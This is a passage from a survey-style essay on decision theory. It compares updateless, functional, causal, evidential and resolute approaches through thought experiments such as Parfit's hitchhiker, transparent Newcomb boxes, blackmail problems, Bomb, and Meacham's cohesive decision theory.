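The agent finds the best map, *f**, and only then looks at its input and returns *f**(X). With two labels and two answers, there are four maps. The two that give the same answer on both labels are worth nothing, and the other two are each worth $20 in total. These two tie, so the program also needs a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as alphabetical order. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way.

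An agent that considers one output at a time can also settle for too little. Suppose someone shows it the result of a coin toss and lets it choose $10 or $20, but pays only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If it expects it would have chosen $10 then, its best output now is $10. An agent that compares input-output maps sees that choosing $20 in both cases is better. A comment under Dai's original post describes the revised rule as a giant table. The agent's creator, with unlimited time, fills in the best output for every input, and the agent looks up the row for its input.

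### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

The updateless answer looks more natural in Parfit's hitchhiker than in counterfactual mugging, where the agent pays for something that can no longer happen. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive and hand it over. The driver can't enforce this but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) analyse the case in *Functional Decision Theory* and put the value of being rescued at $1,000,000.

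Once in the city, neither a causal nor an evidential decision theorist has anything to gain by paying, so both would keep the money. The evidential decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is good news about what is inside, but here she already knows that the driver has rescued her, so all she would learn by paying is that she is $1,000 poorer. If they know in the desert that they would keep the money, they can't honestly say that they will pay, and the driver leaves them there 99 times out of 100. Judged in advance, keeping the money is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010.

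The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem comes from Gary Drescher. The agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if it forecast that she would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full, and otherwise left B empty. There are four policies:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|
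| take B only | take B only | $990,000 |
| take B only | take both | $990,010 |
| take both | take B only | $10,010 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |

An updateless agent follows the policy in the second row, so when she sees a full box B she leaves the other $1,000 behind. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take everything, since they can see the money and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. They therefore follow the policy in the last row and usually find B empty.

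Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem precisely equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker, and the payoffs support this. If the agent takes both boxes whenever B is empty, each outcome is worth exactly $1,000 more than its counterpart in the hitchhiker case, so the better policy is ahead by the same $979,010 in both problems. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes here. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains this, because refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life.

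In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues instead that the rational choice is to take both boxes, which guarantees $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with $1 million. Both sides accept the numbers in the table but disagree about whether a policy's success makes an act rational for someone who can already see what is in the boxes.

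Another problem for evidential decision theory is that it can recommend paying to avoid free, accurate information. Suppose an agent who follows it could put on a blindfold before seeing the boxes, and the predictor forecast what she would do blindfolded. She would then face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so she would take one box and expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 with her eyes open. By her own theory, she should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An updateless agent would pay nothing for it, because she would take one box either way.

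She sometimes loses a great deal by being this consistent, though. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can release information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 unless she hands over $1,000. The blackmailer threatens her only after predicting that she will pay, and mistakes a refuser for a payer nine times in 10,000. A policy of paying invites blackmail and costs $1,000 every time, while a policy of refusing costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900. So an agent who receives a blackmail letter still refuses and loses the million, even though she knows the blackmailer has mispredicted her. She would pay if such mistakes happened more than once in 1,000 times. Critics have devised a case called Bomb in which the agent dies by following her policy.

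### How an updateless agent uses evidence

An updateless agent can still respond to what she sees, although the name suggests that she ignores it. In 2024 the researcher Martín Soto described updateless agents as facing a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage, and sometimes wrote as if they were afraid to learn. Yudkowsky replied that this was not updatelessness as he understood it. He wrote that an updateless agent responds to new information as her past self would have wanted her to in that branch, so she should never need to remain ignorant of anything. Soto agreed that she can make her acts depend on what she learns whenever her prior favours doing so, but he still worried that a bad prior may lead her to do so in the wrong cases.

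The best policy for the transparent boxes is a small example of Yudkowsky's point. It assigns one act to a full box and another to an empty one, so the agent has to see whether the box is full to know which act to take.

Her beliefs are also ordinary. Suppose that in the mugging, after she has seen the coin land heads, someone who has predicted nothing offers her an even-money bet that it landed heads. She takes it, because a policy of accepting that bet after seeing heads wins in every world where it applies. If you ask her how the coin landed, she answers correctly. She differs from other agents only when she compares policies, because she still gives the tails world half the weight.

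### What the agent treats as depending on her

The rule leaves open how to calculate u(π, *w*), because it doesn't specify what else would be different if the agent followed another policy. A causal decision theorist would count only what her policy causes, while an evidential decision theorist would count whatever it is evidence for. Dai's agent counts everything that depends on the output of its algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly divide Dai's theory into two ideas: choosing among policies, and treating one's choice as the output of a procedure.

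The twin prisoner's dilemma shows that these ideas are independent. An agent plays against an exact copy of herself. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Neither player observes anything before choosing, so there is no evidence to update on. A causal decision theorist treats the other player's choice as fixed, like the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem, so she defects, and she would still defect if she were updateless. But if the agent thinks of herself as settling what their shared procedure outputs, either both players get 2 or both get 1, so she cooperates.

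Yudkowsky had been developing this second idea under the name of timeless decision theory. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a reply to a question from Dai, sums it up as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Functional decision theory is the later, published form. Its formula is easiest to understand next to its rivals. Each kind of agent picks the act that maximizes an expected utility:

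- Evidential: E(utility | observation, act)
- Causal: E(utility | observation, do(act))
- Functional: E(utility | do(procedure's output on this observation = act))

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and stands for an intervention, which changes a variable and whatever depends on it while holding everything else fixed. A functional decision theorist intervenes on the output of her procedure, so any accurate prediction of that output changes too. She also doesn't condition on her observation, which enters the formula only as the input to the procedure. This is why she leaves the $1,000 even when she sees that box B is full, because when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a world in which the predictor foresaw this and probably left B empty.

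As written, the formula compares single acts, as UDT 1 does. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that compares whole policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Dai's formulation uses a mathematical intuition that gives probabilities supposing that the algorithm returns a certain output. It doesn't require interventions, and is closer in form to evidential decision theory.

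Soares and Fallenstein give three blackmail problems that distinguish the possible combinations. In each, an honest researcher who can predict a wealthy trading program's actions demands $100 million from the program.

*Evidential blackmail.* A program faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real, and demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. An evidential agent that receives the demand pays, because it reasons that paying means there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But before any demand arrives, a policy of paying costs 0.004 × 150 + 0.996 × 100 = $100.2 million on average, and a policy of refusing costs 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. An evidential agent that compares policies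 at that point therefore chooses to refuse.

In *counterfactual blackmail*, the researcher can deploy a virus that will cost the program $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and does so only after predicting that the program will pay. Once the virus is in place, causal and evidential agents both pay because paying loses less. An agent that picked its policy before the researcher obtained its code would refuse, so the researcher would never deploy the virus.

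In *retro blackmail*, the researcher makes the same threat but bases the prediction on a copy of the program's original source code. Nothing the program does now can causally affect what that copy does. An updateless causal agent therefore treats the researcher's decision as fixed and judges that a policy of paying would cost less if the virus came. If it were certain that the copy would pay, it would even give up $49 million to avoid a modification that made it refuse. An agent that sees itself as choosing the output of its decision procedure expects the copy to refuse if it does, so it refuses.

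| Agent | Evidential blackmail | Counterfactual blackmail | Retro blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | refuses | pays | pays |
| Evidential | pays | pays | pays |
| Updateless causal | refuses | refuses | pays |
| Updateless evidential | refuses | refuses | refuses, if it expects the copy to choose as it does |
| Dai's or functional | refuses | refuses | refuses |

The same distinction matters in counterfactual mugging if the predictor scans the agent's brain before tossing the coin. Paying cannot cause the reward once the scan is done, so an updateless causal agent who compares policies from a standpoint between the scan and the toss refuses to pay. An updateless evidential agent pays, because she still treats her paying as evidence of what the scan revealed. The causal agent must compare policies from a standpoint before the scan to choose the $450 policy.

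Updateless evidential agents and functional decision theorists can still disagree about whether mere correlations should affect a choice. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. An agent who treats her choice as a sign of whether she has the lesion will refrain, and a policy of smoking can be as bad a sign as the act. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion neither runs her decision procedure nor contains a model of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused, because it requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires. But the same question arises in Newcomb's problem when the predictor relies on the agent's genes. A functional decision theorist's answer should depend on whether the predictor uses the genes to work out what her reasoning will conclude, or relies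 only on a statistical association.

The algorithmic version also requires reasoning from false mathematical statements, which the plain causal and evidential versions do not. It is a mathematical fact that a deterministic procedure has only one output on a given input, so asking what would happen if it had another output means assuming something mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and they consider it the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

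Soares and Fallenstein examine one attempt, in which the agent searches for proofs of the form "if the procedure selects this policy, the result is that outcome", beginning with the best outcome. The search gives the right answer in retro blackmail, but it can fail elsewhere because in standard logic a false statement implies everything. For example, High might bring 3, Medium 2 and Low 1, while the procedure always outputs Low. One can then prove that it never outputs Medium, and hence that if it outputs Medium the result is 3, so the search may return Medium as the best choice. This problem doesn't arise when the search examines itself, because if it could prove that it wouldn't select some policy, it would select that policy and contradict the proof. The problem remains for simpler procedures, however, and the search works only where there are proofs to find, whereas an agent facing a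 fallible predictor needs probabilities.

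## The case for choosing afresh at every point

When the time comes to choose, resolute and updateless agents sometimes pass up the act that would then serve them best. Most decision theorists think this is irrational. They think an agent should choose the best act still open to her, judging only by what she now believes and wants.

Defenders of choosing afresh can agree with McClennen and Dai about which plans and policies are good. Parfit's hitchhiker should, if she can, sign a contract in the desert that fines her $5,000 if she doesn't pay the driver. Paying will then be her best act in the city, since it costs $1,000 and refusing costs $5,000. If nobody offers her a contract and she reaches the city anyway, she should keep her money. The value of binding herself was a reason to sign a contract in the desert, but it gives her no reason to act in the city as if she had signed one.

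She can also bind herself by changing her character. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) proposes judging acts, rules and dispositions separately, each by what it would cause. It can then be right to become someone who refuses blackmail, but still wrong to refuse when a blackmailer turns up. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests in *On Functional Decision Theory* that different desires would also make her refuse. Someone with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay, so refusing is her best act by ordinary standards. Schwarz would design an agent for a world like ours to follow causal decision theory and care about others.

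Schwarz uses a variant of Newcomb's problem in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (2021) to show that settling everything in advance can even do harm. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take one box. The agent may also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it, but not how it will land. Before learning what is in the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

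If she makes these choices one at a time, she can take one box, bet that the prediction was right and end up with $125. But on the version of causal decision theory that Schwarz considers, she could not choose that plan as a whole. If she were sure of carrying it out, she would be sure that the box held $100, and she would then prefer to take two boxes and bet that the prediction was wrong, for $175. The only plan she can settle on is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction was wrong, which is worth $75 on average. Dai's agent would not have this problem, because it treats the prediction as depending on its policy. Causal decision theorists therefore can't assume that more control over their later choices must help them.

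### What adopting a plan could do

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends separability by asking what happens when a resolute agent adopts a plan. Gustafsson finds six accounts of this in the literature and rejects all of them. The book's examples are money pumps, but most of the objections also apply to the saver and to the chooser in the Allais tree.

On the most straightforward account of resolute choice, the agent acts against her preference. Gustafsson answers that her preferences already cover everything she cares about, so if the saver prefers, all things considered, to spend on payday, it would be irrational for her to save. Gauthier had replied to this kind of objection that carrying out a plan can leave the agent better off than if she had never adopted it. By her January utilities, the saver gets 10 if she keeps to her plan, whereas without it she would have joined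 the payroll scheme and got 8. But by payday it is too late to join the scheme, and her alternative to saving is to spend, which she prefers.

Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines two further defences of resolute choice. The first is that a rational agent may be right not to reconsider her plan. This could help a saver who puts the money aside without thinking about it, but not one who has already begun to wonder whether she should. The second, from Gauthier and McClennen, is that an agent should follow whichever way of deliberating serves her best. A critic can reply, as MacAskill does about dispositions, that the way that serves her best sometimes produces irrational acts.

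Perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences or leaves her unable to do anything else. Gustafsson argues that in either case adopting the plan is an extra option, like joining the payroll scheme, and belongs on the decision tree. An agent who has that option should take it if its drawbacks are small enough, and one who lacks it has to choose as before. Gustafsson also finds it implausible that people lose the ability to break their plans simply by making them. And if an agent has to change her preferences to avoid trouble, that suggests something was wrong with the old ones. McClennen could accept that resoluteness is an extra option and still say that most people can be resolute without giving anything up. He and Gustafsson would then disagree mainly about what people are able to do.

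The agent might also care about keeping to her plan for its own sake, which some writers describe as a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that this should count among her overall preferences, which would then be about outcomes such as "the treat, after breaking my plan". But the fact that she once made a plan does not seem worth caring about in itself, and in the Allais tree the 89% branch that made the plan attractive is no longer possible once she reaches the choice.

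Resolute theorists can answer that she valued the plan as a whole, so the branches that did not occur helped make it good. In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. The coin favours Abigail. If the mother considered only what could still happen, she would apparently want to toss again, since she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat. It seems reasonable for her to give Abigail the treat without another toss, because Benjamin has already had his chance.

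Gustafsson thinks the mother cares about a difference in the outcomes. Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. Once the description of the outcomes includes fairness, the mother can ignore the rest of the tree. I doubt this answer settles the Allais tree.

If the chooser there follows Buchak's rule, she cares about how a gamble's outcomes are spread, which is not a feature of any one outcome. Gustafsson has shown that the mother doesn't need to be resolute. It is harder to show that someone who cares about the spread must stop caring about it once the chance event is over.

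On the mildest account, she follows the plan unless she prefers not to. The plan would then affect her choice when she is indifferent or cannot compare her options, but it wouldn't make her save on payday or take the sure thing in the Allais tree. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in deviating from the plan even in the cases where it would affect her choice.

Most of these objections don't apply to updateless agents. Such an agent never had to adopt a plan, so she doesn't need adopting one to change her preferences or restrict her options. If her probabilities express how much she cares about different worlds, as Dai suggested, paying in counterfactual mugging doesn't go against her preferences. She does violate separability, because her choice to pay depends on the tails branch, which she can't reach from that point. But to persuade her, a critic would have to explain why she should disregard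 worlds that her evidence has ruled out.

### An earlier self as another person

One explanation is time-slice rationality, a view the philosopher Brian Hedden set out in 2015. He argues that what a person should do now depends on what she now believes and wants, and that her earlier self has no more authority over her than another person would. So on his view, the saver's resolution in January doesn't oblige her to save on payday, just as her advice to a friend wouldn't oblige the friend to save.

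This directly challenges resolute choice, at least where the agent needs an earlier decision to override her present preference. It also gives critics an argument against updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, paying is the better policy only from the standpoint of someone who doesn't know how the coin landed. The agent already knows when the predictor asks her for $100, and she can ask why she should adopt a less informed standpoint. She may never have had an earlier self who knew about the game and wanted her to pay.

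An updateless agent can answer the objection from time-slice rationality if she cares about the tails world. That concern is one of her present desires, so she can act on it without deferring to anyone. The objection therefore counts against updatelessness mainly for agents who care only about the world they are in, and most people asked for $100 would describe themselves that way.

A person who chooses afresh at every point can make a series of choices that leaves her worse off than another series would have. Hedden replies that the same thing happens to rational players in the prisoner's dilemma. Gustafsson also rejects resolute choice but doesn't accept this reply. The two prisoners want different things, whereas the time-slices in Gustafsson's examples share their preferences and know what the earlier ones did, so they should be able to coordinate. Hedden's comparison works better for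 Irene, whose preferences change, than for the Allais chooser, whose attitude to risk stays the same. A defender of expected utility would say that the Allais chooser ends up worse off because of this attitude.

### One choice, considered twice

The philosopher Brian Weatherson's Single Choice Principle concerns decision trees in which an agent makes only one choice. Before the chance event, she can ask what to do if she reaches that choice, and once she reaches it, she can ask what to do now. According to the principle, these are the same question, so she should give the same answer both times.

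The principle doesn't determine what that answer should be. A resolute chooser satisfies it by giving the answer that looked best at the start, and an updateless agent by giving the answer her best policy assigns. The principle supports choosing afresh only if asking what to do in some situation means supposing that one is already in it. Someone who wonders at breakfast whether to take an umbrella if it rains imagines a wet day and ignores the dry ones. If all conditional plans work like this, the argument counts against both theories, because they let branches that do not occur affect the answer. Their defenders will reply that the umbrella is a special case, in which the dry days happen to make no difference.

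The principle is also hard to satisfy for people who choose afresh. In the Allais tree, a sophisticated chooser prefers the sure thing at the start but the gamble when she comes to choose, so her preference between the same two options changes. To satisfy the principle without considering branches she can no longer reach, she has to evaluate gambles in some other way, such as by their expected utility.

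In counterfactual mugging, if the predictor scans the agent after she has decided what to do on heads, deciding to pay may earn her $1,000 on tails even though paying itself does not, much as forming an intention earns the money in Kavka's toxin puzzle. Whether to adopt the plan is then a different question from whether to pay. After the scan, a causal decision theorist favours refusing, both before the toss and after heads. An evidential decision theorist may favour paying before the toss but would refuse after heads. Expected-utility maximizers who follow causal decision theory are therefore better placed to use this argument than others who choose afresh.

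### Bomb

MacAskill argues that functional decision theory gives a much worse recommendation than any of these. In a case called Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and she must pay $100 to take it. Left is free but contains a bomb if a long-dead predictor forecast that she would take Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion times, and it has left a note saying that it forecast Right and put the bomb in Left. If she takes Left, she will burn slowly to death. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

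Causal and evidential decision theorists pay the $100. A functional decision theorist takes Left, and so does an updateless agent if the forecast was about what she would do in exactly this situation. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs, which happens with probability 1 in 10²⁴. Left is the better policy unless burning to death is more than 10²⁶ times as bad as losing a dollar. People accept far greater risks of death to save $100, for example when they drive to a cheaper shop.

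MacAskill appeals to Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. An updateless agent violates this principle when she pays in counterfactual mugging, when she leaves $1,000 behind after seeing that box B is full, and in Bomb, where her choice kills her.

The decision theorist Abram Demski, replying in comments on the essay, compares the agent in Bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in the gambler's favour and then complains that the bet was irrational. Demski thinks we should judge agents across all the cases that could have led to the problem, weighted by their prior probabilities. Nearly all agents who would take Left see no bomb and save $100.

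A gambler who has lost can't take the bet back, but the agent in Bomb hasn't taken Left yet and can still save her life for $100. Demski has to say that an agent who would back out at this point never had the good odds, because the predictor would have foreseen it. That is true, but MacAskill can accept it, because it is about what kind of agent to be.

MacAskill also offered a more everyday counterexample, in which someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. A theory that relies on the prior would seem to require her to choose avocado. Demski points out that it would not, because the best policy according to the prior is to eat whichever one she turns out to prefer. The objection works only where, as in Bomb, what the agent would do in one situation affects what happens in another.

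In another comment on the essay, a reader points out that Bomb is ambiguous. The predictor makes its forecast by simulating the agent, but MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the real agent can take Right without affecting the forecast, and updateless decision theory recommends doing so. If the simulated agent does see a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. The commenter grants that a purely selfish person should take Right in that case, because the choice matters to her only if she is real. Updateless decision theory can't give this answer, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

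*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied 2026) removes the ambiguity by making the boxes transparent, dropping the simulation and specifying that the predictor predicted what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left. In this version, taking Right covers the agent's living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up, but the updateless agent still takes Left and dies.

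Bomb itself is a weak objection to resolute choice. The agent has made no plan, and she couldn't have influenced the forecast by making one after the predictor died. If she were resolute and judged plans by what they cause, she would plan to take Right. Guaranteed Payoffs is a stronger objection. It forbids drinking Kavka's toxin once the money is in the bank, and it forbids Irene to stay on her diet once she would rather give up. But it doesn't apply to the Allais tree, where the agent can't know how the gamble would turn out.

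### Paying for what one already has

In the main example of *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blackmailer threatens to ruin the agent unless she makes a one-time payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but not perfectly, and nobody will ever blackmail her again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone. Functional decision theory tells her to refuse, for the same reason that it tells her to refuse a demand for $1,000. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table," but admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

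In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So the theory recommends having children. This case is awkward for Demski's reply because agents who would take Left in Bomb hardly ever see the bomb, but a man who follows the theory here makes himself miserable whenever he faces the choice.

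One could object that father and son don't run the same procedure, which is a problem for functional decision theory in particular. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. Whether the two run the same algorithm seems to depend on how people read the sign, so there may be no fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm. MacAskill also points out that a predictor could use a crude statistic, such as a tendency of Scots to take one box and the English to take two. A functional decision theorist would then probably take both boxes, although the case for taking one never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Demski agrees that the theory lacks an account of what depends on an agent's choice, but thinks causal decision theory will eventually need one too. These objections don't count against an updateless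 agent who evaluates her policies evidentially.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives a case in which the predictor does simulate the agent. Everyone has fallen into a deep sleep. The predictor forecasts, with 99.9% accuracy, whether the agent would painfully cut off her leg thirty years after waking, and wakes her only if it expects that she would. Suppose waking is worth 100 to her and losing the leg is worth −30. A policy of cutting it off has an expected value of 0.999 × 70 = 69.93, and a policy of keeping it has an expected value of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. An updateless agent who wakes therefore cuts off her leg thirty years later. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this can't make her any more likely to wake up, because she is already awake.

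Defenders of updateless theory reply that agents who would keep the leg hardly ever wake, so on average they do far worse. By the same reasoning, Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver, though he loses $1,000 rather than a leg. Many people who would pay the driver will still refuse to cut off the leg. The greater loss may explain some of the difference, but so may gratitude to the driver, which is a reason to pay in the city even if updateless theory is wrong.

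Bentham's Bulldog concludes that functional decision theorists have confused useful dispositions with rational acts. In an essay published nine days later, Schmied offers them a way to accept that distinction. People can commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has done so takes Left in Bomb out of loyalty to her past self, while admitting that the act is irrational. Schmied thinks the usual updateless view is closer to the truth and offers the reframing mainly to make that view's recommendations easier to accept.

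If updateless theorists adopted it, they would be conceding that the rational act is the one that is best from the agent's current standpoint. They would also need the agent to have actually made the commitment. By causal standards, a commitment can't improve a forecast made before it. Schmied considers this problem negligible for humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter.

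## From commitments actually made to commitments one would have made

In the philosopher James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, a psychologist who predicts people very accurately stops an agent on her way to the bank one Monday and offers her a $1,000 bill. He tells her that on Friday he predicted her answer. If he expected her to refuse, he put $1,000,000 in her account, and if he expected her to accept, he put in nothing. Refusing the bill corresponds to taking one box. Suppose the agent first hears of all this on Monday, so she couldn't have resolved to refuse before he made his prediction.

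Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that resolute choice can't help her. Greene pictures a resolute chooser as someone who drops an anchor when she sees which plan is best and later judges her acts from that point. If she had heard about the offer on Thursday, she could have resolved to refuse, and the psychologist would probably have foreseen it and deposited the million. But she first heard on Monday, so she has no anchor. If she judges acts by what they cause, she accepts the bill and probably finds nothing in her account. An updateless agent refuses whether she heard on Thursday or on Monday.

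An evidential decision theorist also refuses on Monday, even if she never resolved to, so the example separates the two views only for agents who think causally. Counterfactual mugging separates them for evidential decision theorists too. An agent who first hears of the game after the coin has landed heads has no plan to carry out, so if she is resolute but not updateless, she keeps her $100.

Suppose two resolute agents differ only in whether they received a letter on Thursday describing the offer. On Monday, the one who received it should refuse the bill and the other should accept it, even though neither can affect the money by then. A defender of McClennen could reply that whether someone ought to be at a café at noon can also depend on whether she said she would be. But a promise gives another person a claim on her, whereas McClennen defended resolutions by their benefits to the person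 who makes them.

By that standard, requiring an actual resolution is expensive. McClennen criticized the sophisticated chooser for paying a modest binding fee, but here a lost letter leaves the resolute chooser about $999,000 poorer. Greene cites Andreou's *The Newxin puzzle* (2008) for the general pattern that a rule requiring an actual commitment sometimes brings less success than one allowing merely hypothetical commitments. Andreou argues that anyone who revises the standard picture of rationality to bring it closer to success will have to revise it more radically than the debate had suggested.

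McClennen could try to stop short of that. The sophisticated chooser in the Allais tree could have adopted a better plan at the start but didn't, while the agent on Monday never had a chance to influence the psychologist by resolving anything. He could therefore say that the agent on Monday passed up nothing. His critics say something close to this about the resolute plan, which they think was never available either.

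### Gauthier's proposal

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier calls a disposition to choose rational if someone who has it can expect at least as much utility from her choices as she would get with any other disposition. Resolutions play no part in his theory. Greene restates Gauthier's criterion in terms of plans. An agent should do A at time *t*₁ if, at some earlier time *t*₀, following a plan that includes doing A at *t*₁ maximizes expected utility.

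The proposal doesn't specify *t*₀, and what the agent should do depends on it. On Thursday, the best plan is to refuse the bill, because the psychologist will probably foresee this and deposit the million. By Saturday he has made his prediction, so by causal standards a plan to accept is better by $1,000 whether or not he deposited the million. If *t*₀ can be any earlier time, the proposal implies that the agent should both refuse and accept.

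One way to complete the proposal is to say which moment counts. McClennen picks the moment when the agent resolves on a plan, which gives no guidance to an agent who was not forewarned. Gauthier later revised the theory in another way, and *Assure and Threaten* (1994) also requires that the agent do better by carrying out the plan than if she had never adopted it.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

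Judging everything from the agent's starting point avoids the choice between Thursday and Saturday. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, arrives at a theory of this kind through a puzzle from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve, one at a time, within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so under both causal and evidential decision theory she should accept each piece as it comes. She accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

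Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blamed Eve's inability to bind herself rather than the decision theory. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, and that doing well in that problem doesn't excuse what the theory recommends when she can't. Omniscience would help her too, and lacking it wouldn't excuse the theory either. Her inability to bind herself would excuse the theory only if no theory could help an agent who can't, so Meacham constructs one that can. It tells her to do what she would have bound herself to do if she could have.

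The theory ranks comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem, and a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (her degrees of belief), her current utilities and the acts open to her. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy CS is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(*w* : CS) × iu(*w*), summed over every world *w*

where ic stands for her initial credences and iu for her initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder that causal and evidential decision theorists fill in differently. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to the problem she is in.

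As under Dai's rule, what she has learned affects which act the strategy assigns but not how she ranks the strategies. Meacham points out that, unlike the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen, the theory requires no willpower, plans, foresight or earlier commitment.

Meacham prefers to read "initial" credences as those the agent ought to have with no evidence, which philosophers call ur-priors, although one may doubt that a standpoint with no evidence should govern anyone's choices. The term could also mean the first credences she ever had, but it seems arbitrary to give those more authority than, say, her last ones. A second version of the theory uses her current utilities instead of her initial ones and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been. If we treat January as the saver's starting point, the first version requires her to save on payday, while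 the second lets her spend.

Hypothetical commitments can also do worse than actual ones. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she would start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. It evaluates each strategy by supposing that she follows it, and so ignores her doubts about whether she would. A resolute chooser could consider whether she was able to keep to the same plan, and stay at home if she wasn't.

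Eve's case shows another use for real resolutions. Accepting only the first *n* pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so a larger finite number is always better and no strategy is best. Meacham lets an agent in this position follow any strategy that comes close enough to the limit. But for any piece Satan offers, some such strategy accepts it and stops later, so Eve can accept every piece without ever violating the theory. If she had resolved to stop after a hundred pieces, then under McClennen's theory she could not rationally take the next one. Her actual resolution is useful because it selects one of many good plans when there is no single plan she would have bound herself to.

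### The date of the prediction

In the evidential version of cohesive decision theory, ic(*w* : CS) is the initial probability of *w* given that the agent follows the strategy. She therefore refuses the bill no matter when she first heard of the psychologist, for the same reason that an evidential decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

In the causal version, ic(*w* : CS) is the probability that *w* would come about if she were to follow the strategy, and this raises an awkward question about time. Greene supposes that the prediction takes place at noon on July 1, 2017. If that moment is still ahead, binding herself to refuse would bring the agent a million dollars. If it has passed, she would only lose $1,000. But an agent with no evidence whatsoever doesn't know the date, so she needs a probability *p* that the prediction is still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor,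 refusing is the better strategy if

*p* × 999,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000

which means that *p* must be above 0.001. If the psychologist deposited only $2,000, *p* would have to be above 1/2.

Greene doubts that anyone could say what *p* should be. Even if someone could, the agent's answer would depend on how early the prediction falls among all the dates at which she might find herself, which seems irrelevant to whether she should take the bill. If the psychologist made his prediction before she was born, *p* is zero and she accepts. Meacham uses this case against ordinary causal decision theory. Even a causal decision theorist who could bind herself would be too late to influence the prediction, so being unable to bind herself can't be what makes her poor.

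The evidential version does not depend on dates, but in the smoking lesion problem it recommends not smoking, which Greene considers the wrong answer. Greene wants a theory that recommends both refusing the psychologist's bill and smoking. The causal version recommends smoking, but it recommends refusing the bill only for some values of *p*. Greene suggests that functional decision theory might recommend both, because it doesn't rely on causes or dates.

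### Testing decision theories by their results

Greene himself proposes studying decision theories roughly as a pharmacologist studies drugs, by changing one thing, holding other causes fixed and observing the effect. For Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment is enough because the description of the case determines the payoffs, but the result depends on what the experimenter changes.

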